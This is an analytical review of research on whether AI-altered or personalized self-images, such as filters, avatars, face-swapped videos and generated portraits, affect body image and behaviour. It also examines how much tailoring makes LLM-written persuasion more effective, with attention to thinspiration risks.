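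In *Uploading your best self*, Tiggemann, Anderberg and Brown (2020) showed 130 women aged 18 to 30 Instagram pictures of either thin or average-sized women, then asked them to take a selfie and gave them ten minutes to edit it. Women who thought about how others would judge them, or about how they could look better than in real life, tended to be more dissatisfied with their faces (Medical Xpress, 2020). The second thought fits self-discrepancy theory well. However, because every woman saw Instagram pictures and then edited a selfie, the experiment can't separate the effect of editing from that of studying one's own face for ten minutes, or compare the effect of media images with that of edited self-portraits.

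Surveys can cover people's real editing habits, but it is hard to separate the effects of editing from those of low self-esteem. In *The effects of social media and photo editing applications on body image*, young Australian women who edited their selfies more often were also more dissatisfied with their bodies, but only when the researchers did not adjust for self-esteem. Low self-esteem may lead women both to edit more and to like their bodies less, without the editing causing the dissatisfaction. But if editing lowers self-esteem, which then makes women dislike their bodies, adjusting for self-esteem would hide a real effect. Frequent editors were also more afraid of negative judgments and more accepting of cosmetic surgery, even after the adjustment.

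Virtual mirrors use augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a live camera picture, to show shoppers how they would look in makeup. *Augmented self* (Javornik, Marder and colleagues, 2021) compared these mirrors with ordinary ones in three laboratory experiments and measured the gap between how attractive people thought they were and how attractive they ideally wanted to be. According to a summary by Soman and colleagues, the first experiment found that people who already felt good about their appearance had a larger gap after using the virtual mirror, mainly because they rated their actual looks lower. In the second, the gap shrank among people with lower self-esteem because they lowered their ideal.

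The second result shows that a personal image can replace a more demanding standard with a more modest one. It also goes against the expectation that pictures of an improved self hurt insecure people most. But a made-up face is an unusually attainable ideal, since the shopper can buy the makeup and look much like the picture within the hour. The result may not extend to a picture of the same person with a much thinner body.

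### Idealized, neutral and playful pictures of oneself

The main pattern across Soman and colleagues' eight studies is that harm is associated with idealized pictures of oneself, not with neutral or playful ones. If that is right, the harm comes from the standard of beauty in the picture rather than from seeing an artificial version of oneself.

In a survey of 536 British users of Instagram face filters, those with a stronger wish to present an ideal self accepted themselves less (a standardized coefficient of −0.27). Those who used filters to present their true self, or to try out a different one, accepted themselves slightly more (about 0.15 in both cases). Everyone surveyed used filters, so the results can't show that idealizing filters are worse than no filter.

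In a survey of 340 students at San Diego State University, using either appearance-improving or "goofy" TikTok filters was related to greater concern about body image. When the researchers analyzed both kinds together, only the use of appearance-improving filters was still related to it. People who give themselves dog ears may therefore worry more about their bodies than average, but perhaps only because they also tend to use filters that smooth their skin.

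The evidence that neutral pictures are harmless is weaker. In one study, 60 people saw realistic virtual humans built either from scans of their own bodies or from a generic body. Participants identified more with their own doubles and judged the doubles' weight more accurately, which supports the part of the premise about resemblance. But the researchers did not test whether seeing the double made anyone feel worse. They treated self-esteem and worries about body shape as traits that might affect people's judgments. They could also make each body up to 35 percent lighter or heavier, so the doubles were not always neutral copies.

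Another study, with 32 participants, found that self-esteem was about one standard deviation higher when people appeared in video calls as cartoon avatars instead of on camera. The avatars may have helped mostly by hiding people's real faces. Eight of the 32 said their avatar represented their ideal self, so the avatars were not clearly either idealized or neutral.

The pattern therefore comes largely from comparing different technologies, people and questionnaires. The review's exclusion rules also shaped it. Soman and colleagues excluded dissertations, which left out Niu's experiment, in which an idealized face improved mood. They also excluded work from before 2021, including the two experiments on posting and editing selfies. Among the studies they kept, the virtual mirrors had a favorable effect on some people even though the makeup was meant to flatter. It is reasonable to hypothesize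 that only idealized pictures are harmful, but there are already many exceptions for such a small literature.

### Portraits from image generators

*Generative AI-assisted self-visualization and self-concept clarity* (Guan, 2026) describes one of the few experiments with a general-purpose image generator. Guan randomly assigned Chinese adults to three groups. The first group of 80 wrote 80 to 150 words about their own traits, values, interests or plans, and ChatGPT made an image from each text. The second group of 84 did the same for a fictional person or a neutral subject, and the third group of 82 only looked at a ready-made AI image. Each person looked at one picture for 60 seconds.

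People who saw an image based on themselves had a slightly clearer sense of who they were, both immediately and two to three days later (effects of about 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations). They also wrote about themselves, which could explain much of the difference, because neither comparison group in the main analysis did so. Guan also had a group that wrote a self-description but saw no image, but used it only for exploratory comparisons.

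Guan's experiment is relevant here mainly because it shows that researchers can study generated self-portraits under controlled conditions and follow up days later. It provides little evidence about body image, because participants did not upload photographs, the instructions did not ask for a more attractive version of the participant, and Guan measured realism and discomfort but not body satisfaction. The experiment also suggests that a portrait generated from text doesn't automatically resemble the person. Guan had to ask participants how much they identified with the image. The more they did, the more strongly the task was related, through the reflection it prompted, to a clearer sense of self.

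Surveys have linked AI-altered pictures of oneself with worse body image. Soman and colleagues describe two surveys, with a total of 780 users of AI beauty filters, in which people who used the filters more had a poorer body image. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* (López López, Jiménez Arriaga and Miranda García, 2026) reports a survey of 302 children aged 6 to 12 in Mexico City and Guadalajara. Those with more exposure to AI self-images were less satisfied with their bodies (r = −0.42). Average satisfaction was 3.0 in the low-exposure group, 2.7 in the middle group and 2.1 in the high-exposure group. Children whose parents supervised and discussed their use of these tools were more satisfied (r = 0.31).

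A correlation of this size deserves attention, but each of the three surveys measured everything at one time, so they can't show whether exposure or dissatisfaction came first. Dissatisfaction could lead to exposure, since a girl who dislikes her face has more reason to use a filter that changes it.

A third factor could also influence both exposure and satisfaction. López López and colleagues did not record body weight, puberty, family income or total screen time. They list age, sex and school level as control variables, but their reported regression includes only exposure and parental supervision as predictors. Age is an obvious concern, because a 12-year-old may both use more apps and worry more about her looks than a 6-year-old. To produce the whole correlation, a single factor would have to correlate with both exposure and satisfaction at about 0.65 (0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42). Several weaker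 factors could also produce it together.

The survey also measured more than exposure to generated portraits. Its exposure questionnaire covered image filters and asked how much children liked and identified with the resulting pictures. The body image questionnaire also asked about identification with digital versions of oneself, so the two scales partly overlap. The children's average exposure was 2.4 hours a day, which is hard to believe for AI self-portraits alone. It probably includes a lot of ordinary time on apps that have filters, where children also see pictures of other people.

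### The missing measure of attainability

No participants in these studies were asked how attainable they found an improved picture of themselves, or randomly assigned to see either such a picture or a mass media image. Soman and colleagues say that AI self-images feel attainable, but they don't list attainability among the variables for any of the eight studies. They also mention a 2026 experiment by Dietel and Vocks, published after their search, that exposed people to beauty filters on their own and other people's faces. This experiment, which also concerned faces, is close to the comparison Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz made, but Soman and colleagues don't give its results.

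Evidence from face filters could underestimate how attainable a generated body seems. Many viewers presumably know that only surgery could narrow their jaw or enlarge their eyes as a filter does, but they may expect a diet to give them the slimmer body in a generated picture. But to someone who has dieted for years without success, the slimmer body may seem no more attainable than the narrower jaw.

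Whether personalized images are more harmful probably also depends on how much they change the viewer's appearance. Niu describes experiments by Epley and Whitchurch, published in 2008, in which people saw their own portrait among more and less attractive versions of it. They tended to pick an improved version as the original. They also found their own face among strangers' faces fastest when the researchers had made it more attractive. A viewer may therefore not see a slightly idealized picture as an ideal, because she thinks she already looks like that. With larger changes, she is more likely to notice that the picture is a fantasy. An image generator can keep her face recognizable however thin it makes her body, so the picture could still resemble her while showing a less attainable body. The premise that these pictures both resemble the viewer and show an attainable ideal may then hold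 only for small changes, but clinicians worry most about the extreme pictures.

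## Imitating a model that looks like oneself

Most of the experiments on filters and edited selfies asked people how they felt. Pictures of themselves may also change what people do. Behavior can matter more than feelings in an eating disorder, because a person can restrict her food while feeling pleased with her body. The evidence on behavior comes mainly from health psychology and advertising, where researchers usually want people to exercise more, eat less or buy something. Their measures of success often include changes that would alarm a clinician treating anorexia.

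### Why resemblance should increase imitation

In the psychologist Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, people learn much of their behavior by watching others, whom the theory calls models. Whether they imitate a model depends partly on what happens to that model. Bandura, Ross and Ross found in 1963 that children were much more likely to copy an aggressive model who was rewarded than one who was punished. Psychologists call this vicarious reinforcement. Imitation also depends on whether observers believe they can do what the model does, and on how similar to the model they feel.

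People should be more likely to imitate a model who resembles them, because the model's results are better evidence of what their own would be. A beginner who sees a professional athlete get fitter by running may attribute it to talent, but she has more reason to expect the same result if the runner is a woman of her own age and build.

The most convincing model should then be oneself. Researchers first tried this by filming people doing something well and showing them the recording, a method called self-modeling. But a camera can only record what a person can already do, while a virtual model with a tennis beginner's face can serve like a professional.

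### Exercising with one's own avatar

Fox and Bailenson (2009), in *Virtual Self-Modeling*, ran three experiments at Stanford University with models that looked like the participants. They built a three-dimensional head for each participant from photographs and put it on a generic body. In the first experiment, 63 students did an arm exercise with light weights while wearing a headset. Of these, 22 saw an avatar with their own face become slightly thinner with each repetition and wider while they stood still. Another 22 saw an avatar of themselves that never changed, and 19 saw an empty room.

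Everyone could then stop or keep exercising. Students with the changing avatar did another 16 repetitions on average, compared with 1.7 for those with the unchanging avatar and 0.6 for those in the empty room. The difference between the two avatar groups is very large, at about one standard deviation. But nobody saw a stranger's body change, so this experiment can't show that resemblance mattered. Students with the changing avatar may have exercised more simply because a body that responds to every movement makes exercise feel like a game.

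In the second experiment, Fox and Bailenson randomly assigned 53 people to march in place in front of an avatar with either their own face or the face of a stranger of the same sex and roughly the same age. Some avatars lost weight when the participant exercised, and others gained weight when the participant stood still. When the exercise was voluntary, people who saw themselves did 62 repetitions on average and people who saw a stranger did 28, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.02). Whether the avatar lost or gained weight made no significant difference. Both groups saw the avatar's body change, so the game-like feedback can't easily explain why people did more in front of their own face.

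The third experiment tested whether the effect lasted. For just over five minutes, 73 people watched an avatar that looked like them running on a treadmill, one that looked like them standing around, or one that looked like a stranger running. To disguise the purpose, they were asked to memorize numbers that flashed on the avatar's chest, and nobody guessed it. A day later, those who had seen themselves run reported an average of 142 minutes of exercise since the experiment, compared with 67 minutes for those who had seen a stranger run and 62 for those who had seen themselves standing.

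An extra 75 minutes of exercise after five minutes of watching is hard to believe. Fox and Bailenson relied on participants' own reports and did not ask how much they usually exercised. The groups had about 25 people each, so a single participant who trained for six hours would raise a group's average by more than 14 minutes. Answers to the two questions that made up the exercise measure barely correlated (r = 0.18). Fox and Bailenson call the results preliminary.

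Researchers know little about why the virtual self had this effect. Fox, Bailenson and Ricciardi measured how much 10 people sweated, a sign of arousal, while they watched running and standing avatars. Arousal was highest when people saw themselves running or a stranger standing. The first result might explain the extra exercise, but the second is harder to explain.

### Slimmer avatars and eating

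Kuo, Lee and Chiou (2016) applied the idea to food in an experiment with 76 people in Taiwan who wanted to lose weight. In virtual reality, participants saw either their present selves or a thinner version. According to *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, those who saw the thinner version ate less of the ice cream they were given to taste. They also more often picked a sugar-free drink when offered a drink as a reward.

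The size of these effects is unclear. The review *Conversational Agents and Avatars for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors and Lifestyle-Related Behaviors* lists them as 0.35 and 0.29 standard deviations. Those figures look too small for the test results it reports beside them (F = 7.8 and 6.0), which would normally correspond to about 0.65 and 0.57 in two groups of equal size.

Kuo and colleagues explained the result by delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A common formula is:

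value today = A / (1 + k × D)

*A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *k* measures impatience. A reward of 100 that is 10 days away is worth 50 today to someone with a *k* of 0.1 per day, and 67 to someone with a *k* of 0.05. Participants who saw their thinner selves discounted future rewards less, and this statistically accounted for the change in what they ate and drank. As in the dieting experiments, the researchers did not randomly assign the mediator, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

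This kind of patience could help a person whose weight endangers her health. But someone with anorexia may already be giving up meals for a thinner future self, and a picture that makes that future self matter more to her could make her illness worse. *Changing your body changes your eating attitudes* (Tambone, Poggio and colleagues, 2021) also reported that people who embodied a slim avatar became more inclined to avoid high-calorie food, which could be good or bad depending on the person.

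But people don't always copy what they see their own image do. When Fox, Bailenson and Binney (2009) showed people their virtual selves eating, men who experienced the scene as real were more likely than other men to eat candy, while women who experienced it as real were less likely than other women to eat it. Perhaps the women took the scene as a warning and the men took it as encouragement. A therapist who shows a patient an image of herself eating, hoping she will eat more, might therefore get the opposite result.

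Seeing thinner bodies doesn't reliably change behavior either. In the experiments by Mills and colleagues, dieters who looked at thin strangers ate more. *Manipulating Self-Avatar Body Dimensions in Virtual Worlds to Complement an Internet-Delivered Intervention* describes a trial of an online exercise program in which 42 overweight women had an avatar with an ideal body, an avatar with their current body, or no avatar. The program increased exercise, and the ideal avatar reduced anxiety during exercise but did not make the program more effective. With about 14 women per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation, so it could have missed a useful or harmful effect.

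### Appearing in an advertisement

Advertisers can use the same technique by showing a consumer with the product. Ahn and Bailenson (2014) call this self-endorsing and argue that even a slight connection between the physical and virtual self makes a message more persuasive. They tested it in three experiments published in 2011. In the first, people liked a brand more and were more willing to buy it when an online advertisement featured them rather than an unfamiliar person. Photographs worked better than text. In the second, people in virtual reality preferred the clothing brand that their virtual self wore to the one that others wore. The third suggested that being able to interact with the virtual self also contributed to the effect.

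The proposed explanation is self-referencing, in which people relate new information to what they know about themselves. *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement* supports this explanation with an experiment on 63 people. For unfamiliar brands, an advertisement with both the viewer's name and picture produced more favorable attitudes than one with only the picture or neither, and self-referencing mediated the effect.

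There is evidence that a closer likeness is not always more persuasive. The Advertising Research Foundation summarizes a study of AI-generated faces that resembled individual consumers. Moderate resemblance made advertisements more effective, but too much could backfire by causing discomfort and resistance. Fox and Bailenson's avatars were far from lifelike. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in the second experiment rated the resemblance at 2.7 when the avatar had their own face and 2.0 when it had a stranger's. A modern generator produces a much better likeness, but it may not have a stronger effect. However, the discomfort may come from unexpectedly finding one's own face in an advertisement, and people who ask a generator for a self-portrait expect to see their own face.

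These studies measured attitudes and intentions towards ordinary products. An advertisement showing the viewer losing weight with a diet product would combine self-endorsing with vicarious reinforcement, and the behavior involved would be much harder to change than a preference between clothing brands.

### The Proteus effect

People also change their behavior to fit the appearance of an avatar they control, which psychologists call the Proteus effect. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) describes the original experiments, which Yee and Bailenson published in 2007. People with attractive avatars stood closer to another person in virtual reality and revealed more about themselves than people with unattractive ones. People with tall avatars proposed more selfish ways of splitting money than people with short ones. The other person could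 not see these differences, so the participants must have been reacting to their own avatars.

How fit an avatar looks can also affect the person using it. Martin Coesel and colleagues describe a cycling experiment in which people whose avatars looked less athletic felt they were working harder and had faster heart rates.

Two meta-analyses found an average Proteus effect of about r = 0.24 (d ≈ 0.5). One pooled 46 experiments with an average of 84 participants. Smaller experiments tended to find larger effects, and adjusting for this with trim and fill reduced the average correlation to 0.18 (d ≈ 0.37). That is still larger than the usual drop in body satisfaction after seeing idealized strangers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because many Proteus experiments contrast opposites, such as a tall avatar and a short one.

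Some attempts to replicate the effect have failed, particularly with avatars of different genders, and researchers disagree about its cause. Yee and Bailenson explained it mainly through self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes by observing themselves as an outsider would. Others think the avatar primes stereotypes, so that a person whose avatar is dressed as an inventor thinks of inventions. Martin Coesel and colleagues question the self-perception account and consider several alternatives.

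The Proteus effect supports the idea that representations of oneself influence behavior. It is weaker evidence about resemblance, because the avatar need not look like its user. In one experiment, people did better on a cognitive task when their avatar had Albert Einstein's body. People probably feel connected to such an avatar because it moves when they do. In a generated portrait, the viewer recognizes her face but doesn't control the body. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the Proteus effect was stronger in immersive virtual reality than on flat screens, where people normally see generated images.

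### Face-swapped exercise videos

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* used technology much closer to today's generators and followed people for longer. Each face-swapped video lasted 30 to 40 seconds and showed the participant's face on the fitter body they had chosen. In a one-week experiment with 28 people, the videos improved exercise performance at first, but motivational messages in a clone of the participant's voice had no significant effect. A four-week experiment with 31 people then compared the videos with a control condition. Those who watched the videos kept performing better, although they improved more slowly after the second week.

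In interviews, participants said the videos had first motivated them by giving them a clear and attainable goal. They later got used to the videos, but by then they had adopted the person in the videos as their goal. For exercise, this is a good outcome. If the same thing happened with a dangerously thin self-portrait, the goal could remain after the picture lost its novelty and emotional force. A study that measured reactions to the picture would then record a fading effect, even though the goal remained.

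The filter studies didn't measure whether people regard idealized images of themselves as attainable, but at least some participants in the interviews regarded them that way. However, these participants were training for a task at which practice brings visible progress, and they may have thought they could achieve the performance without believing they could have the body.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

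The estimates from small experiments are probably too high. An experiment with about 26 people in each group, like Fox and Bailenson's second, reaches statistical significance only if the observed difference is at least about 0.55 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.3, a significant result would overestimate it by more than 80 percent. Because of publication bias, readers mostly see the overestimates. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Body Ownership Illusions*, Mottelson, Muresan and colleagues (2023) warn that problems in the related research on embodying virtual bodies make it less rigorous.

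The participants were also mostly healthy students. Fox and Bailenson note that their participants were active people in a health-conscious part of the United States, who probably needed little persuasion to exercise. An image might have less effect on people who dislike exercise and more on people who already exercise compulsively.

Few of the studies lasted more than a day, and longer ones don't always include a comparison group. *Triggering weight management using digital avatars* (Jiwa, Nyanhanda and Dobson, 2023) followed people for 12 weeks to see whether slimmer images of their future selves would prompt them to manage their weight. Because this was a cohort study rather than a randomized trial, it can't separate the effect of the images from the motivation that led people to take part.

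Generated images could have weaker effects than laboratory avatars because they are usually flat and still, and nobody has to exercise in front of them. They could also have stronger effects because they are more realistic, people can look at them every day and, above all, users choose the content. Users can depict any goal the generator allows, whereas in most of the avatar experiments researchers chose a goal that an ethics committee would accept.

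### Treatment and restriction

Self-images could also help people recover. *Virtual reality intervention effects on future self-continuity and delayed reward preference* describes a pilot study in which about 20 people recovering from substance use disorders met their future selves in virtual reality. Afterwards they felt closer to their future selves, had less craving and were more willing to wait for rewards. The researchers estimated that the delay at which a reward lost half its value had doubled, so *k* in the formula above had halved. The study compared participants with themselves before the session, so some of the change may have come from the attention they received. But Kuo and colleagues found the same shift towards the future in dieters.

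For anorexia, the most promising use is exposure therapy, in which a patient safely confronts what she fears until the fear weakens. Virtual reality already works well for some phobias. Bailenson and colleagues describe patients treated for a fear of flying who had not relapsed three years later. In anorexia, the patient may fear her own body at a healthy weight, and a headset can show her that body before she gains the weight. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested a similar use for their photo editor.

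Research on virtual bodies gives some support to this idea. According to *Virtual Humans in Virtual Reality Mental Health Research*, a systematic review, people who embody a larger virtual body generally check it more often and feel more anxious and dissatisfied, although one study did not find that the avatar's weight necessarily affected dissatisfaction. Some anxiety is expected at the start of exposure therapy, because patients have to experience the fear to get used to it. The review also describes a method for reducing body-related anxiety in which female students embodied a larger body and then returned to one of normal size. Their task differed from a patient's because they could feel relieved to leave the larger body, whereas a patient has to learn to live in it.

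*The effect of virtual avatar experience on body image discrepancy, body satisfaction* (Park, 2018) summarizes other relevant work. In an experiment with 21 women, seeing a virtual body with a thin belly changed the way they remembered their own bodies. In another study, women with anorexia said they wanted a heavier body than the one they had. That might give a therapist a goal to start from, although the body they wanted could still be far too thin. The largest trial Park mentions involved 163 women with severe obesity. Those who received virtual-reality therapy as well as an inpatient program controlled their weight better a year later than those who only had the program. But the extra therapy may have helped even without virtual reality.

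Imitation can therefore support recovery or restriction, depending on the goal the image shows and whether the viewer accepts it. In anorexia, restriction is easier to achieve. A thinner self-portrait shows a patient what her illness already makes her want, much as Kuo's avatars showed dieters what they wanted. She has to overcome her fear before she can accept a portrait at a healthy weight, so such a portrait belongs in therapy, and she is unlikely to seek it out alone.

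Soman and colleagues suggest that AI self-images might be less harmful when people use them for a specific goal or when the images closely resemble them, but note that researchers have not consistently measured either factor. The behavioral experiments suggest that both factors could increase the danger when the goal is extreme thinness.

Even an accurate image can have unwanted effects. Park made avatars from body scans of 93 healthy adults. The adults were less satisfied with their bodies after seeing their avatars, and those who were more dissatisfied had stronger intentions to control their weight. Park advises caution in using such avatars with patients, because researchers have not yet studied the risks and benefits well enough.

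## Whether personalization makes persuasion stronger

In the avatar experiments, people changed their behavior after seeing themselves, usually without being given an argument for doing so. An AI system can also present arguments tailored to the person. The fifth premise is that content tailored to one person is more persuasive than content made for everyone, even when it encourages harmful behavior. Researchers have tested personalized persuasion in hundreds of experiments, mostly with written messages about politics, products or health. The results conflict, largely because the experiments differed in what they compared personalized messages with.

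Personalization covers three practices. A persuader can match a message to what they already know about someone, as when a charity stresses work experience to students looking for a job. They can adapt during a conversation, as a salesperson does when a customer objects to the price. Or they can put the person into the content, as in advertisements that show consumers their own faces. A generated picture of a user with a thinner body is an example of the third practice, but the largest experiments tested the first two.

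### Messages matched to a person's motives

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer et al., 2022) is a meta-analysis of 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values. For example, a campaign to recruit volunteers can stress useful contacts to people who want to network and benefits to society to people who are altruistic. On average, matched messages were more persuasive than the comparison messages (r = 0.20, or a d of about 0.4). Earlier meta-analyses cited in the paper usually found effects below r = 0.10 for matching a message to someone's age or beliefs about risk.

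The average combines several kinds of comparison. Matching had an effect of r = 0.30 (d ≈ 0.63) when the comparison message conflicted with participants' motives, such as an appeal to liberal values shown to conservatives. The effect was only r = 0.17 (d ≈ 0.35) when the comparison was a generic message that took the same form for everyone. Comparing a matched message with one that puts people off can therefore make the matched message look much better than it is.

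Two later experiments support this explanation. In *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* (Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder, 2025), 689 American adults read messages about a volunteer organization. The messages were less successful when they conflicted with readers' reasons for volunteering. In a political experiment with 1,101 people, appealing to the opposing side's values weakened a message more than appealing to the reader's own values strengthened it.

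The results of matching also vary widely. For most outcomes, the meta-analysis predicts that a new study could find a correlation anywhere from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50. Matching helps on average, but a particular matched message can easily fail or backfire.

### Letting AI write the message

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it cheap to write a separate message for every recipient. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages written by OpenAI's models in seven studies with 1,788 participants, reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In most of these studies, people rated messages written for different personalities or values, such as one iPhone advertisement for outgoing people and another for reserved people. Of 33 tests, 30 pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But a preference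 for the better-fitting of two tailored messages doesn't show that either is better than a generic one.

Only the last study made that comparison. Matz and colleagues knew the personalities of 297 participants from earlier surveys, so they had ChatGPT write advertisements fitted to each person's most distinctive trait. Participants rated a personalized and a generic advertisement for a weekend in Rome, and another pair for Nike sneakers. They rated the personalized Rome advertisement 0.16 standard deviations more effective and would have spent $58 more on the trip. The difference for the sneakers was 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The generic versions came from one-line requests for a short advertisement, so a professional might have written stronger ones.

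Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested personalization in live debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They recruited 900 people to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

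When GPT-4 had these data, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people without such data. If the probability were 50 percent after a debate with a person, for instance, it would be 64 percent after a debate with the personalized GPT-4. But the 81 percent increase combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human opponent with an AI.

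GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 22 percent compared with human opponents, which was not a significant difference. The contribution of personalization alone is therefore:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Giving GPT-4 the data raised the odds by about 49 percent. That would still be a large effect, but it was barely significant (p = 0.04), and only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Human debaters who received the same data were, if anything, less persuasive than those who didn't. Salvi and colleagues found hardly any difference in measured writing style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data, so we can't tell from the style how personalization helped.

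### Large experiments with small gains

Much larger studies have found less benefit from personalization. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment with 8,587 participants on four political issues. Microtargeting means tailoring political messages to individuals or small groups. Some participants read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to as many as nine of their demographic and political attributes. Others read either a message tailored to the wrong attributes or the best untargeted message GPT-4 could write, and a control group read no persuasive message.

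Averaged over the four issues, correctly targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points compared with the control group. The untargeted message moved it by 6.20 points and the wrongly targeted messages by 3.12. The difference between correct targeting and no targeting was not significant (p = 0.226). However, the untargeted message did significantly better on two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO. Giving GPT-4 more attributes to use made no significant difference either.

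Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what people in particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with two researchers behind the ChatGPT studies that one null result doesn't show that AI personalization can't work.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The researchers personalized some conversations by giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal data, or using such data to select its most persuasive replies. Overall, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than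 1 point in any experiment.

Other changes increased persuasion more than personalization did. When the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, a conversation moved opinion by 8.34 points. When they told it to provide facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.60 points. These conversations contained more fact-checkable claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model can therefore persuade people of something harmful without knowing anything about them in advance.

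*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* describes two further experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, on immigration and on whether teachers should express their views in class. Generic messages, microtargeted messages and direct conversations were about equally persuasive, moving opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between methods, so they could have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

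Research published in 2026 has not settled the disagreement. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized donation appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, describe the effectiveness of personality-tailored AI messages as inconsistent across contexts, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the findings on personalization conflicting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) can't resolve the conflict because it compares AI with human persuaders, not personalized messages with generic ones.

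### The right comparison

The effect of a personalized message has two parts:

personalized − no message = (generic − no message) + (personalized − generic)

The term in the last brackets is what personalization adds. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the calculation is 4.83 = 6.20 + (−1.37). The targeted messages clearly worked, moving opinion 4.83 points compared with no message. They did 1.71 points better than wrongly targeted messages but 1.37 points worse than the generic message, and neither difference was significant. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons could report that personalization works well, helps a little or does slight damage, depending on which one.

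| Study | Comparison for the personalized message | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues | Messages that conflicted with people's motives | r = 0.30 |
| Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues | Generic messages | r = 0.17 |
| Matz and colleagues | Generic advertisements | d = 0.16 for a trip, 0.08 for sneakers (not significant) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human opponents without personal data | 81 percent higher odds of greater agreement |
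| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4 without personal data | About 49 percent higher odds |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4's best generic message | −1.37 points (not significant) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversations without personalization | 0.43 points |

Even the studies that made a suitable comparison disagree about the size of the gain. The meta-analysis found an effect size of 0.35 for matched over generic messages. The gain of 0.43 points in political opinions would be an effect size of about 0.02 if those opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points.

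Part of this gap probably exists because Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people in one study and 804 in another also rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. But people can rate a message as persuasive without acting on it. Matz and colleagues found weaker effects on what people would pay than on their ratings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI system's emotional language and apparent personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

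A conversation also adapts to the person even when the AI starts with no personal data. In the British experiments, participants in the unpersonalized groups could tell the model what they thought and why, and it could respond. The gain of 0.43 points therefore measures only the added effect of having personal data at the start, which may be small because participants soon reveal much of that information anyway.

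Adapting during the conversation could have a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with two of the models changed opinions 41 and 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. But a conversation also lasts longer and has room for more facts, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference. The two American experiments found no clear advantage for conversation.

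The generic alternative to a personalized image is the mass media ideal, which is often persuasive because professionals design it to appeal to as many people as possible. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that generic advertising usually reflects a country's dominant values, so it already matches many of the people who see it. A personalized version of the dominant standard of beauty may give a woman who already shares that standard little extra reason to pursue thinness.

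Personalization could add much more for people whom the mass media ideal doesn't suit. Suppose a generic message already suits 80 people in 100, and personalizing it adds 2 points for each of the other 20 and nothing for the rest. The average gain would be 0.4 points, close to the figure from the British experiments, but all of it would come from those 20. This would fit Winecoff and Klyman's account, in which the mass media ideal didn't affect many people because it seemed irrelevant to their culture. The political experiments don't show whether the small average gain was distributed this way.

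### From words to pictures

Experiments that personalize the picture itself are much rarer than those that personalize text. The personality study in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) varied the words of the advertisements but kept the images identical. *PVP* (2025) comes closer, with a large collection of images, ratings of their persuasiveness, and information about the raters' psychology. Viewers' psychological characteristics significantly affected their ratings, so people differ in which pictures they find persuasive. But the researchers did not measure behavior, and ratings of persuasiveness are a weak substitute.

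Findings about text may not apply to pictures, because the two probably persuade in different ways. In the British experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. A portrait contains hardly any checkable claims, but it can make a goal vivid or suggest that the viewer could reach it, as the face-swapped exercise videos did. Showing the viewer's own face might help more with this than tailoring helps an argument about sanctions. The advertising experiments with consumers' own faces give this some support.

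### What carries over to thinspiration

Most participants in these studies read or argued about topics they had not chosen, such as sneakers or school uniforms. In the two American experiments, every persuasive message opposed the participant's existing view, and Salvi and colleagues told participants to argue against their opponents. Someone who asks an image generator for thinspiration has chosen the topic and already wants to be thinner. The picture could strengthen that desire or make her more likely to act on it, without needing to change her mind.

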